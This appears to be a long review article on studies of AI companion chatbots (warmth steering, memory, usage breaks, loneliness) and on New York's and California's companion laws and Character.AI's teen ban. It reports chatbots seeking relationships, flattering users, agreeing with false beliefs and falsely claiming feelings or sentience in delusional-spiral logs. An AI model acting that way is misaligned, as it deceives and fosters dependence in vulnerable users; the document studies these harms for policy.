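Liking, attachment and the wish for AI companionship in future were all highest at about +0.5, and lower at +1, the warmest version. Kirk and colleagues suggest that an AI that is too emotional, or claims too many human experiences, puts people off in the way an almost-human robot does.

This makes it hard to draft a rule. Banning only the most effusive behaviour would remove the version that users already resist and leave the one that creates more attachment on the market, but banning all warmth would remove much that people enjoy. The trial also can't show which trait a regulator should target, because the vector changes humour, simulated feelings and self-disclosure together. A chatbot that jokes but never claims to have feelings might produce most of the attachment or hardly any of it.

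Commercial models have been getting warmer. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 prompts to each of 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, score the replies for relationship-seeking. The scores rose by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. The researchers estimate that the typical 2025 model seeks a relationship about as strongly as the steered Llama does at a λ of 0.27, which is below the strength that had the largest effects. The scores come from one reply per prompt, so they don't show how the models behave after weeks with the same user.

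Giving the AI a memory had no clear effect on how much participants liked it and little effect on most other measures, although 84% of those whose AI had a memory recognised that it was personalised, compared with 33% of the others. Memory did make the AI seem slightly more like a friend (3 points) and AI in general seem more conscious (4.5 points). Warmth may create an impression of being remembered, which could explain why memory added so little. Participants rated the warm versions as more personalised even when those versions had no record of earlier conversations. The result gives little support to limits on memory of the kind that California and New York took up in 2026, at least as a way of reducing attachment within a month. However, the trial tested only four weeks of short summaries, so the result may not apply to two years of shared history.

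### No benefit to health, and no measured damage

If people grow attached to an AI that makes them less lonely or depressed, the attachment may be worth having. Kirk and colleagues used standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing, and combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. After a month, the warm and cold groups didn't differ on either score. The estimates were precise enough to make an average difference much larger than a tenth of a standard deviation, itself a small effect, unlikely in either direction.

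The warm versions temporarily improved participants' moods. Participants rated their mood before and after each conversation, and the warm AI left them feeling about 3 points more positive than the cold one. This advantage also shrank over the month.

Both sides of the argument about AI companions can use these results. The warm AI didn't provide the lasting support that its makers might advertise. But making the AI colder didn't improve measured health either, so a provider couldn't use this evidence to promise that toning down its chatbot would make users healthier. Kirk and colleagues think the more likely harm in the general population is displacement, where time with the AI replaces sleep, exercise or friends, but ten minutes a day is too little to test that properly.

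The subject of the conversations made a small difference to emotional health. At the end of the month, people who discussed their personal concerns were 0.09 standard deviations worse off than people who discussed policy. Compared with people who had only one session, the policy group had improved and the personal group had stayed the same. The researchers therefore describe the emotional conversations as a missed opportunity more than a direct harm, but this reading depends on the comparison with the one-session group, which they didn't randomise. It is also unclear why discussing policy with an AI for a month would improve emotional health.

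### From one person in 23 to a million users

Kirk and colleagues use a measure from epidemiology, the number needed to harm, to show what the pattern of wanting more and liking less could mean at scale. This is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one extra person to be harmed. To calculate it, researchers subtract the share of people harmed in the comparison group from the share harmed in the exposed group, then divide 1 by the result.

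In the second version of the paper, the pattern appears in one additional person in every 23 with a warm AI compared with a cold one, or about 43,000 in every million. For people who discussed emotional matters with a warm AI, compared with people who discussed politics with a cold one, it appears in one additional person in every 11, or about 91,000 in every million. The first version had 20 and 12 instead of 23 and 11, which would give 50,000 and 83,000 in every million, so all of these figures are approximate.

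The figure of 91,000 combines a change in the system with a change in how people use it. A provider can make its chatbot less warm, but it can't easily make users discuss topics like energy policy instead of personal problems like divorce. The figure of 43,000 is a better guide to what changing the system alone might achieve, though it too depends on several assumptions.

The million would have to be regular users, not British adults in general. The survey before the trial found 4% daily use, so a million British adults would include only 40,000 daily users. If one in 11 of them showed the pattern because of the warm, emotional conversations, that would be about 3,600 people. Daily users may also differ from people researchers pay to talk to an AI. Participants who already used AI heavily reported 11 points more separation distress than those who rarely or never used it, and were 20 points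 more likely to want AI companionship in future.

The alternative would also have to be as cold as the one in the trial. Moving a typical 2025 chatbot from 0.27 to 0 is a much smaller change than moving from the warm versions to the cold ones, and would presumably prevent fewer cases. The trial included nobody under 18, although teenagers are the main concern of most of the new laws, and it can't show whether the effect would grow or fade over a year. Llama 3.1 is also much less capable than the chatbots people use in late 2026. A more capable model might create stronger attachment by being better company, or it might give more useful help.

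Finally, a person can enjoy the AI a little less each week and feel a little sadder when the week ends without being harmed. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of bonds with robots and chatbots. The reviewers concluded that the studies fell short of showing true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. The trial doesn't contradict them, because it found an early warning sign and did not clinically diagnose dependence. Participants could press a button to report harm during any conversation, and nobody used it for anything serious. The 43,000 are best understood as people who might be at greater risk, not as people with an addiction.

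### What a provider could do with the results

The trial shows that a developer can adjust how strongly a model seeks a relationship in small steps without making it noticeably less capable. Reducing relationship-seeking may also make the model less sycophantic, because sycophancy fell along with warmth. On a sycophancy test, the steered Llama scored 89% at a λ of +1.5 and 37% at −1.5. *Training AI chatbots to be warm and empathetic makes them less factually accurate* (Dolan, 2026) describes research with consistent results, in which models trained to be warm made more errors and agreed more often with users' false beliefs, especially when the user seemed vulnerable. For someone with delusions, a less sycophantic model could matter more than a drop of a few points in attachment.

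Steering a model requires access to its internal numbers, so a company that rents its model may have to rely on written instructions, which are less precise. Steering also takes some control away from the user. If the provider fixes the chatbot's warmth, a lonely user can't talk a cool chatbot into playing a devoted partner, and a user who is tired of a warm one's affection can't ask it to stop. Kirk and colleagues mention the tone settings that OpenAI now offers as another way to give people a choice.

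Participants came to like the cold versions more over time, which is encouraging for a provider that wants to make its chatbot less warm. But they had agreed to come back every weekday and were paid for it. Ordinary users might leave after the first dull conversation, and the researchers acknowledge that they don't know whether a less friendly AI would keep its users. The first company to make the change could lose customers to a warmer rival before they got used to it, which is an argument for a rule that binds all providers at once.

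Training on ratings of brief exchanges also favours warm AI, because its advantage is biggest at the start. In the first session of this trial, the warm versions scored 11 points higher for how engaging they were, nearly three times their lead at the end. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025), a researcher at the AI Security Institute, also criticises training methods that optimise for short-term preferences.

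Collecting the ratings a month later would solve only part of the problem, since people still found the warm versions more engaging after 20 sessions. To train a chatbot that is good for its users, a developer would also have to measure their attachment and wellbeing, and sometimes choose behaviour they enjoy less. Kirk and Summerfield, in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, had already argued for balancing immediate wellbeing against long-term autonomy and for protecting human relationships. The difficulty is that a company would be overriding what its customers say they like because of a risk that most of them will never notice.

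Reducing an AI's warmth is harder still when people already have a companion. Everyone in the trial kept the same version throughout, so it can't show what happens when a provider makes a familiar AI colder. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports research in which some users grieved when an update changed their companion's personality. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes people who try to get the old relationship back by giving the AI instructions on how to behave or moving the relationship to another platform. Steering makes it technically possible for a provider to lower the warmth gradually, but nobody in this trial experienced such a change, and some users might object even more if the company hadn't told them about it.

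## Experiments that varied how much people used chatbots

Kirk and colleagues varied an AI's behaviour and kept people's daily time with it about the same. Other researchers have left companies' chatbots unchanged and varied how much people used them, or whether they used them at all. The results are relevant to use-side measures such as time limits, which are based on the assumption that less use means less harm.

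### Heavier users fare worse, but that doesn't show why

Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab, working with OpenAI, asked 981 American adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever the participant chose. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's joint summary with the MIT team, gives as examples a personal prompt for help reflecting on what one is grateful for and a non-personal prompt about whether remote work makes companies more productive. The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

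The assigned voice and topic had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes. OpenAI's early summary mentions some differences, such as more loneliness among people with personal topics, but several of them depended on how much people used the chatbot. People who chose to talk for longer were lonelier, socialised less, and showed more dependence and problematic use. These links were small, as Guingrich and Graziano (2025) point out in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*.

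The experiment doesn't establish that long sessions did the damage, because the researchers randomised the voice and the topic but not the time participants spent chatting. Suppose a participant's relationship ends in the second week. She spends an hour with ChatGPT every night because she is home alone, and she is lonelier at the end of the month. The data would link her long sessions to her loneliness, although the break-up caused both. She might even have been lonelier without the chatbot. Random assignment spreads people like her evenly across the three voices, so a comparison between voices is fair, but they may still be more common among people who had long sessions. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start doesn't solve this, because her loneliness began later.

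OpenAI acknowledges in its summary that these correlations are not causal. Over the four weeks, participants on average became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT caused either change.

### Giving people a companion

To measure the effects of chatbot use, researchers have to decide who uses the chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano, at Princeton University, randomly assigned 183 American adults either to chat with Replika or to play New York Times word games, such as Wordle, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Word games make a good comparison because they also involve sitting alone and typing words into a phone. Participants uploaded screenshots to prove they had done their daily task, and 155 finished the study.

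At the end, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. This makes a large effect unlikely but provides little evidence about a small one. With fewer than 80 people in each group, a trial can reliably detect only differences of nearly half a standard deviation (a measure of how far people typically are from the average) or more, and most effects in this field are much smaller.

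After one week and again after two, people using Replika reported a stronger wish for company and support than the word-game players did, at about 1.9 versus 1.5 on a five-point scale. The gap had closed by day 21. A chatbot that encourages people to seek company could explain the early difference, but so could one that leaves them unsatisfied.

Guingrich and Graziano also found that participants who most wanted company at the start tended to see Replika as more humanlike. Those who saw it that way reported larger effects, mostly good, on their relationships with family and friends. But their scores on a separate social health questionnaire didn't change accordingly, so they may have overestimated the benefit. Participants with more signs of psychological vulnerability did not report larger effects.

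Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika group who answered a follow-up survey had continued to use it, compared with 62% of the word-game group. This is reassuring about people who try a companion because a researcher asks them to, but it is weaker evidence about people who seek one out. The comparison is also with Wordle, which many people play habitually.

Other trials have had mixed results on whether a companion relieves loneliness. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 first-semester students at the university. Some texted another first-year student each day, some texted a supportive chatbot, and some wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*,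 notes that the students paired with a person had briefly met that person face to face beforehand, and that the chatbot may have had no memory of earlier conversations. Either could have put the chatbot at a disadvantage.

De Freitas's review also covers more favourable results. In earlier experiments by De Freitas and co-workers, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a stranger, and more than watching YouTube. Over a week, people felt this relief each day, but it didn't build up. In a six-week study, college students who used a companion designed for wellbeing did better than students who received nothing. Without a group doing some other supportive daily activity, it's unclear how much of the benefit came from the chatbot itself.

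### Two weeks without AI

By 2026, it was getting hard to find people who didn't already use AI, and people who have just tried a chatbot may respond differently from those who have relied on one for two years. Zhao, Wang and colleagues therefore took AI away from regular users (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026). Zhao told Dolan that the team wanted to study the effects of sustained use, and of the mundane tasks that make up most of it (*A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, 2026).

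The researchers recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned 306 of them to give up AI assistants for 14 days. The other 319 gave them up for one day. This short break was meant to make the study's purpose harder for the comparison group to guess and to limit how many of them dropped out. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from other devices, such as phones.

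Participants reported on their loneliness, mood and social lives before, during and after the break. The results below show how much more the two-week group changed than the one-day group.

| Outcome | Effect of the longer break, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break | −0.16 |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 |
| Feeling supported by other people | +0.10 |
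| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 (not statistically significant) |
| Emotional state | No significant change |
| Time spent working | −0.05 (not statistically significant) |

The effects on loneliness are small enough that most people would probably not notice them in a friend. A fall of 0.10 standard deviations would move a participant from being lonelier than 50% of the group to being lonelier than about 46%, and the later figure of 0.16 would move them to about 43%. If one person were picked at random from each group during the two weeks, the person on the longer break would be the less lonely of the two about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

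The estimate is also imprecise. Zhao and colleagues recruited enough people to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations and found one a third of that size. Repeated surveys improved the precision, but the true effect during the break could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 0.2 standard deviations. The researchers also changed their main statistical method after registering their plan, although the original method gave similar estimates.

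Dropout is another concern. Of the people on the longer break, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, who stood to earn much less. If the people who left the one-day group were lonelier or less lonely than those who stayed, the comparison would be biased, and statistical corrections can only partly fix that. About one in five of those who finished the longer break had also used AI during it, which probably made the measured effect smaller than that of a complete break.

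The table doesn't rule out that giving up AI improves people's mood, because Zhao and colleagues' experiment was too small to detect an effect the size of the one from leaving Facebook. Allcott, Stroud and Tucker (2025) report on two much larger experiments in which people left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 American election. Leaving Facebook improved emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations and leaving Instagram by 0.04. Zhao and colleagues' estimate two weeks after the AI break was 0.08, slightly more than the Facebook effect. But only 442 people answered, so that result could easily have been chance.

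It is also unclear why loneliness stayed lower after people got their chatbots back. The two-week group reported using AI less afterwards than the one-day group did, but among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT usage data, use did not differ significantly between the groups. Perhaps people had got into the habit of seeing friends, or believed the break had changed them more than it had. Loneliness was also self-reported, and people knew they had gone two weeks without AI, so their expectations could account for some of the result.

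### The people a chatbot replaces

Of the 625 participants, 84% used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversation topics the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Giving up a tool used mainly for work would not obviously make people less lonely.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that chatbot use displaces contact with other people. This could happen because time with a chatbot leaves less time for friends, or because the chatbot answers questions that would have been a reason to talk to somebody. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe instead of calling their mother misses the conversation they would have had, as does someone who brainstorms with it instead of with a colleague.

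Several results fit this explanation. The two-week group had more social interactions each day, and the gap widened as the break went on. They did not work noticeably longer or shorter hours, so the extra contact doesn't seem to have come out of working time, though hours don't measure how much they got done. When the researchers asked people on the longer break how their social lives had changed, 42% of the answers described an improvement, and about as many described little or no change. But only 8% explicitly mentioned asking people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Others said they had more free time or felt more present in conversations. Displacement in the narrow sense, where someone uses a chatbot instead of phoning a person, is therefore probably only part of the explanation.

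Nearly 80% of the participants had used AI socially at some time, even if only rarely, so some of the effect may come from giving up those conversations.

If displacement does explain much of the result, better chatbot behaviour would not prevent it. Training ChatGPT not to flatter or cling to people would not bring back the call to the mother, because a plain, accurate recipe replaces that call just as well as a gushing one. The harm would come from the system's usefulness, which providers are trying hardest to improve. More capable AI could make the problem worse, since there would be fewer questions that a colleague could answer better.

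Zhao and colleagues nevertheless want AI assistants designed to support contact between people, for instance by helping a group find common ground or work together. A chatbot could also suggest asking a colleague who knows the project, a system-side measure that the experiment didn't test. Users might find such suggestions annoying, and sending customers elsewhere for answers is against a provider's commercial interest. Referring people to others makes more sense when a user says they have spoken to nobody all week than when someone asks how long to boil an egg.

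### Following the same people for a year

Two weeks is too short to show how use and loneliness affect each other over time. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. According to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026), 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. In each survey, 26% to 30% of respondents had recently used a chatbot for social purposes, which included asking for advice on life decisions.

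People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for social purposes by the next, four months later. Increased use, in turn, predicted more isolation, but this second finding depends on a single question about isolation. When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer predicted feeling less connected. They urge caution because the analysis was exploratory.

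Only the link from loneliness to later chatbot use held up on both measures, and it gives a reason to doubt that the correlation in the MIT trial shows chatbots making people lonelier. If lonely people turn to chatbots, heavy users will be lonelier than light users even if the chatbot does no harm. Surveys that follow the same people can show which change came first. They can't rule out that something else caused both, although Folk and Dunn accounted for events such as moving house and breaking up with a partner.

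Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI, for whom companionship is a more common use, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used it intensively at the start tended to use it more for companionship a year later and to tell it more about themselves, even after the researchers accounted for how people had used it at first. People who start using a chatbot for entertainment may therefore come to use it for companionship.

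How much people used the chatbot at the start did not directly predict their wellbeing a year later. But those who were heavily engaged at the second survey had lower wellbeing, and the difference was mostly associated with spending less time with other people in person. This is consistent with chatbot use replacing time with people. The pattern was similar for intensive use, companionship and self-disclosure.

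Zhang and colleagues measured in-person contact only in the second survey, at the same time as the chatbot use and wellbeing it is supposed to link. The results would therefore look the same whether people turned to Character.AI after losing touch with friends during the year or lost touch because they used it. The estimated effect through lost contact was also only about 0.02 standard deviations. And 63% of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the recruitment website. Those who came back had used the chatbot less intensively and had lower wellbeing at the start, so the study lost many of the heavy users who were most important to follow. The researchers corrected for the differences they could measure.

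The two-week break is better evidence for the claim that AI use causes loneliness than either of these longer studies, because participants were randomly assigned to take it or not. The longer studies are more useful for showing that loneliness leads people to use chatbots and that heavy use tends to last.

### From a paid break to a limit on use

Even a convincing result from two weeks without AI would be hard to apply to a law. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people who were willing to give up AI for 40 dollars a week, and paid the two-week group an 80-dollar bonus for complying. People who feel they can't get through the night without their AI companion would probably have refused, and governments write rules about dependence for those people. A break might help them more than it helped the average participant, but it might also harm them, since some people grieve when an update changes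 their companion's personality.

OpenAI and MIT's work suggests that an average can easily miss this group. Alongside the trial, OpenAI ran an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions. It found that emotional engagement was rare and was concentrated in a small number of people, even among heavy users of voice mode. If a break helped one in 50 users a great deal and made no difference to the rest, an experiment on 625 people would probably find an average effect close to zero.

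These studies also included only adults. A teenager who loses access to a chatbot might spend the time with school friends or move to another app. No one can infer which is more likely from results for adults with jobs and partners.

The treatment was total abstention from AI assistants, including for work. No law imposes that, and Zhao and colleagues don't recommend it, because people would lose the benefits of AI too. New York's notices and the time reminders in China's 2026 rules let users keep talking. An age limit on companion apps goes further, but a teenager could still use a general-purpose chatbot for homework, which is closer to what the adults in the experiment gave up.

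The experiment also gives little support for a cap aimed at people who spend many hours a day with AI. The fall in loneliness was no greater for people who had used it for longer each day, but it was greater for those with older ChatGPT accounts, perhaps because AI had become part of more of their routines. A daily limit would leave most of those routines in place, since a task such as asking for a recipe takes less than a minute.

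Finally, reducing displacement only helps people who have someone else to talk to. If a time limit ends a chatbot conversation, a user with no friends still has to find someone. Many of Zhao and colleagues' participants evidently had family, friends or colleagues they could ask. In the UBC trial, the students who became less lonely texted each day with a partner the researchers had found for them.

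## The first New York and California laws: telling users they are talking to a machine

New York's and California's first companion chatbot laws, both passed in 2025, require providers to tell users that the chatbot isn't human and to have a plan for users who mention suicide. Neither law restricts users by limiting how long they can talk to a chatbot.

### What the two laws require

New York's rules are in *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), part of that year's budget. They took effect on 5 November 2025 and were the first of their kind in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) followed in January 2026.

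| Duty | New York | California | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot isn't human | Everyone, at the start of a conversation, but no more than once a day | Known minors always; others only if a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human | Use-side |
| Repeated notice | Everyone, at least every three hours | Known minors, at least every three hours by default, with a reminder to take a break | Use-side |
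| Warning about suitability | None | Notice that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | Use-side |
| Suicide and self-harm | Reasonable efforts to detect and address it; referral to crisis services | A published protocol to prevent such content; referral to crisis services | System-side |
| Sexual material | None | Reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from showing known minors explicit images or urging them to engage in explicit conduct | System-side |
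| Reports to the state | None | Yearly from July 2027 | Accountability |
| Who can sue | The attorney general | Anyone injured by a violation | Accountability |

Both laws allow an app to tell a user that she isn't communicating with a human and then, in its next message, that it missed her all day.

New York's suicide protocol is mostly about what the user says, since the provider has to look for signs of suicidal thoughts and respond with a referral. California's protocol must also stop the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content for the user. Davis Polk, another law firm, points out that New York's law doesn't explain what counts as an "expression" of self-harm, or which efforts are reasonable beyond the referral.

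The two laws also define a companion differently. New York covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. It exempts any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. California covers chatbots capable of meeting a user's social needs, and exempts work tools only if they are used for nothing else.

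Fraser and colleagues conclude that California's law appears to cover ChatGPT, but New York's may not. New York's law also applies only to chatbots with all three features, so a provider could argue that its chatbot is exempt because it never asks about feelings unprompted. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) calls for regulation that unambiguously covers general-purpose chatbots.

New York's law lets only the attorney general sue, although Fraser and colleagues describe both laws as letting victims sue. The attorney general can ask a court to stop the violation and impose a penalty of up to $15,000 a day, or about $5.5 million for a full year. In California, an injured person can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. Someone who never got a break reminder would have to show that this injured them, which sounds difficult. A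 family whose child mentioned suicide and got no referral would probably have a stronger case.

### Whether users need telling

Most users seem to know what they are talking to, although the notices are based on the theory that people become too attached partly because they lose sight of this, and that a reminder will correct it. Data & Society, an American research institute, spent over a year talking to people who use chatbots for emotional support, as well as to therapists, engineers and others. *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* (Oduro, 2026) reports that the participants generally knew they weren't talking to a human and found comfort in it anyway. *She’s Like a Person but Better* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar mixture of attachment and awareness, based on a survey of 204 people and interviews with 30 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika.

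California's legislature seems to have partly accepted this, since it requires a notice for most adults only when a reasonable person would be misled. A service with "AI" in its name may almost never have to show them one.

But people can know they are talking to a machine and still forget it during a conversation. The users interviewed for *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026) alternated between treating the AI as a partner and as "just a machine". Some said a repetitive reply or an abrupt change of subject had reminded them what it was. Better chatbots will make fewer of these mistakes, so a scheduled notice might become more useful.

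Other users misjudge whether the chatbot is sentient, as every participant did in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026). One of them told the chatbot that it was as self-aware "as I am as a human", which suggests that this person already knew it wasn't human. New York's notice would not have contradicted this person's belief that the chatbot was self-aware. Higley (2026), in *Ask the expert*, quotes the law as also requiring a statement that the AI "is unable to feel human emotion", but the enacted text contains no such words.

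The chatbots in these logs also encouraged the mistake. For all but one participant, the chatbot claimed to feel emotions or otherwise presented itself as sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 3.9 times more likely to make or imply such a claim in its next three messages. A notice every three hours would have to counter these claims. The study concerns delusional spirals, so it can't show how common these beliefs are among ordinary users.

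### Why knowing doesn't prevent attachment

The British trial suggests that even users who keep in mind that they are talking to an AI can become attached to it, since all the participants had knowingly signed up to talk to one.

Fraser and colleagues trace the explanation to Joseph Weizenbaum, who built a simple chatbot called Eliza in the 1960s and noticed that people responded to it socially. Language and back-and-forth conversation trigger such responses automatically, whatever the person believes on reflection. Someone may be absorbed while chatting but judge the chatbot more coolly before or afterwards. Some users deliberately let the chatbot seem human because that makes the conversation more rewarding, much as people at the cinema don't keep reminding themselves that the actors are acting.

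People value chatbots partly because chatbots are available at 2 a.m. and people don't expect them to judge. Neither reason depends on the chatbot being human.

Users also have to pay attention to the notice. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), which is about warnings that an AI's answers may be inaccurate, describes how people start to treat a warning as background text when they see it repeatedly. A New Yorker who opened a companion app every day could see the same notice 365 times a year.

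Many users may never see the three-hour notice. Davis Polk notes that New York's law doesn't say when one interaction ends and another begins. Ten half-hour conversations in a day might therefore never trigger the notice, although they add up to five hours. In California, a 16-year-old who gave a false age won't get the break reminder unless the provider knows the user is a minor.

### The argument that reminders could do harm

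Public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media and technology researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo think reminders might make matters worse. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises the case they made in a February 2026 opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*.

One of their concerns is that reminders could increase attachment. People confide in chatbots partly because they believe a machine won't judge them or repeat what they say. Confiding in someone tends to make people feel closer to them, and this seems true of chatbots too. A reminder that the listener isn't human could therefore encourage a user to reveal more and grow more attached. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026) found that people who saw AI as non-human, and also felt that it followed their way of thinking, tended to disclose more to it. This is a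 correlation, and disclosing more may instead have led people to feel better understood.

The claim that reminders make users confide more is hard to reconcile with the claim that users already know they are talking to a machine. A reminder might have this effect by bringing the fact to mind at the right moment, but studies of what people know can't establish that.

The concern about distress seems stronger, because a reminder can hurt even users who already know they are talking to a machine. Laestadius says that for an already isolated person, a reminder may "backfire by making them feel even more alone". *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), an analysis of posts by Character.AI users, likewise found that the chatbot's artificial nature could cause pain.

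Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear that, in the most extreme cases, a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts if a user comes to believe that dying would let them join the chatbot in its own reality. They mention a young person whose final message expressed such a wish. The case is a reason to write the notices carefully, but it doesn't show that a reminder played any part in the death.

The whole argument rests on indirect evidence. There appears to be no published experiment that showed reminders to some companion chatbot users but not others and compared how attached or distressed they became. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo call for this kind of research themselves. The State News' *AI companion chatbots regulations are being reevaluated as they expand* (2026) quotes their article's claim that there is "no indication" that reminders discourage attachment. That is a fair criticism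 of the laws, but there is also no direct evidence that reminders increase attachment.

An experiment would be fairly easy to set up. The British trial, for example, could have shown a notice to a randomly chosen half of its participants. That might have revealed a change in attachment or mood, though 2,000 people are far too few to detect a rare effect on suicide.

Differences between states might also help. By mid-2026, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), Colorado, Georgia, Iowa and Rhode Island had joined New York in requiring three-hour reminders for all users. Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon required them only for minors, as California does, while Connecticut and Washington required reminders every three hours for adults and every hour for minors. Once these laws are all in force, researchers with access to providers' data could compare adults in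 Colorado, who get reminders, with adults in Oregon, who mostly don't.

### What notices might still be good for

Even a small benefit can justify the notices, because they cost providers little and take users only a moment to read. Requiring a company to state one true fact also interferes less with speech than telling it what its characters may say. Adults who want a devoted AI companion can still have one, and the notice corrects the occasional user who thinks the companion is human.

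A break reminder has a better rationale than a notice about what the chatbot is, because it doesn't assume the user is mistaken. A teenager can know she is talking to a machine and still lose track of time. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, presented her state's law partly as a way to interrupt people during long sessions, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State* (2025). But the notice New York requires doesn't mention taking a break, and California's does so only for minors.

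Several critics would rewrite the notices instead of abolishing them. Oduro wants the notices to describe the chatbot's limitations, the risks to mental health and the signs of dependence. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* proposes telling people when they sign up that talking to an AI may, over time, make them less inclined to turn to other people. Either change would give users information they might not already have. But users would see a sign-up warning before they had any reason to think it applied to them.

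The critics disagree about when to show the notices. Oduro would require them during emotionally heavy exchanges, when a user may be most open to the chatbot's influence. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo suspect that a reminder could do more harm then than in a lighter conversation.

Wording could explain some of the disagreement. Someone in tears may react differently to "you have talked here every night this month" than to "you are not communicating with a human", and an experiment could compare the two. Timing the notice well also requires software that can recognise distress, so it would raise the same detection problem as the crisis protocol.

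Oduro doesn't think better notices will be enough and also wants limits on behaviour that fosters dependence, for users of all ages. New York went partway in October 2026 by banning a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

### The first year of enforcement

When New York's first law took effect, Attorney General Letitia James said she wouldn't hesitate to hold companies to account for unsafe AI products (WSHU, 2025). A year later, she doesn't appear to have brought a case under it.

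Her office has used other means. In October 2026, she and other attorneys general asked the court handling Character.AI's bankruptcy to require child-safety and privacy protections if the company is sold, according to *New York AG seeks child safety and privacy safeguards in Character.AI bankruptcy* (2026). In November she announced an AI enforcement unit. *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026) lists the duty to disclose that a chatbot isn't human among the rules the unit can use, and says the office was still building the team.

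California will start to collect some evidence in July 2027, when providers must begin telling the state's Office of Suicide Prevention what their protocols are and how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. Those figures won't show how many suicidal users the software missed or whether anyone contacted the services they were referred to. The reports won't cover the notices either, so they can't show how many teenagers closed the app after seeing a break reminder.

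## Keeping minors out: Character.AI's age limit and the laws on age checks

Break reminders and crisis referrals leave a teenager free to keep talking. In October 2025, Character.AI went further and announced that it would ban under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters from 25 November. According to Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, the company acted at least partly because of questions from regulators. Several families were also suing it.

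Before setting the age limit, Character.AI had tried changing the system by giving teenagers a separate version that restricted romantic and other mature conversations. But the company's statement, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), raised concerns about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". A filter can block a sexual reply, but it does little about an attachment that grows out of hundreds of harmless replies. This may have been the company's reason for the limit, or its lawyers may have wanted teenagers excluded.

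### What closed and what stayed open

In the four weeks before the deadline, Character.AI limited under-18s to two hours of chat a day and then reduced the limit. After the deadline, they could still use the characters to create videos, stories and streams, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. eMarketer's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* notes that they could also generate images and reread their old chats. *Character.AI will offer interactive 'Stories' to kids instead of open-ended chat* (Silberling, 2025) describes the main replacement, a form of interactive fiction called Stories. Teenagers could put a favourite character in an adventure, but they could no longer have an open-ended chat with it about, for example, a bad day at school.

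The age limit is a use-side measure, because adults, and teenagers the company mistakes for adults, get the same replies as before. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called it a "good first step". But she told Nolan that it did not change the design features that make people dependent, and that those features affect adults too.

### What happened to the teenagers

SiliconANGLE reported that about 10% of Character.AI's 20 million users, or roughly two million people, stood to lose access. There appears to be no published measurement of how many of them stopped talking to chatbots, got round the limit or moved to another service.

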